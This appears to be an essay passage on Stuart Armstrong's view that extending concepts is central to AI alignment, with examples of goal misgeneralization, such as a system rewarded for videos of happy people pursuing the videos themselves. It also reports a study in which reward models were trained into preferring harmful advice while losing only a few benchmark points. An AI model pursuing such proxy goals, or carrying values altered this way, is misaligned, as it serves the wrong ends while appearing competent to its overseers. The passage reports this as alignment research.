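Armstrong regards extending concepts as the centre of the alignment problem. As an AI system becomes more capable, its model of the world changes, and a goal defined in the old model can go badly wrong in the new one. In the AXRP interview, he connects this with Nate Soares's concern that abilities may at some point generalize much more easily than values. No one has a definition of a flourishing world that holds in every future an advanced system could bring about, so Armstrong thinks any successful approach must include a way to extend the definition.

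He doesn't think theory settles whether this is possible. People have extended their values tolerably well before, even though those values are not fragments of one complete, consistent set that a system could discover. In his example, people extended the declaration that all men are created equal to include votes for women, which most of the signatories did not intend.

A sceptic could argue that capable models will solve most of the problem without special methods, because a current language model can already explain what developers probably meant by "dog" or "harmful advice", and its grasp of their intentions should improve with its other abilities. Armstrong partly agrees. If developers train an AI on videos of happy people and reward it for happiness, the simplest goal that fits the data is to produce more such videos. But he expects a system with a good model of the world to find "make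 actual people happy" among the next simplest explanations, far ahead of anything about share prices or the moons of Jupiter. He believes this strongly but says he hasn't proved it.

Even if he is right, a system that finds the intended meaning may not act on it. In his example, the goal of producing videos still fits the training data better, so something has to make the system choose the intended one. Puri and Prakash's reward models show that a model's values can change greatly with little loss of competence. After the harmful training, they preferred harmful advice in most cases, but their overall scores on a standard test of reward models fell by only about five points, from 83.8% to 79.0% and 78.5%. They still outscored an unaltered reward model built on Qwen.

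The sceptic's argument is therefore most convincing for a system that already bases its decisions on what people meant. Better understanding would help such a system treat new subclasses better, at least where people had meant something definite. In the case of the wolfdog in the park, it could work out that the two residents had different reasons for supporting the rule and predict what each would say, but it would still need some way to decide between them.
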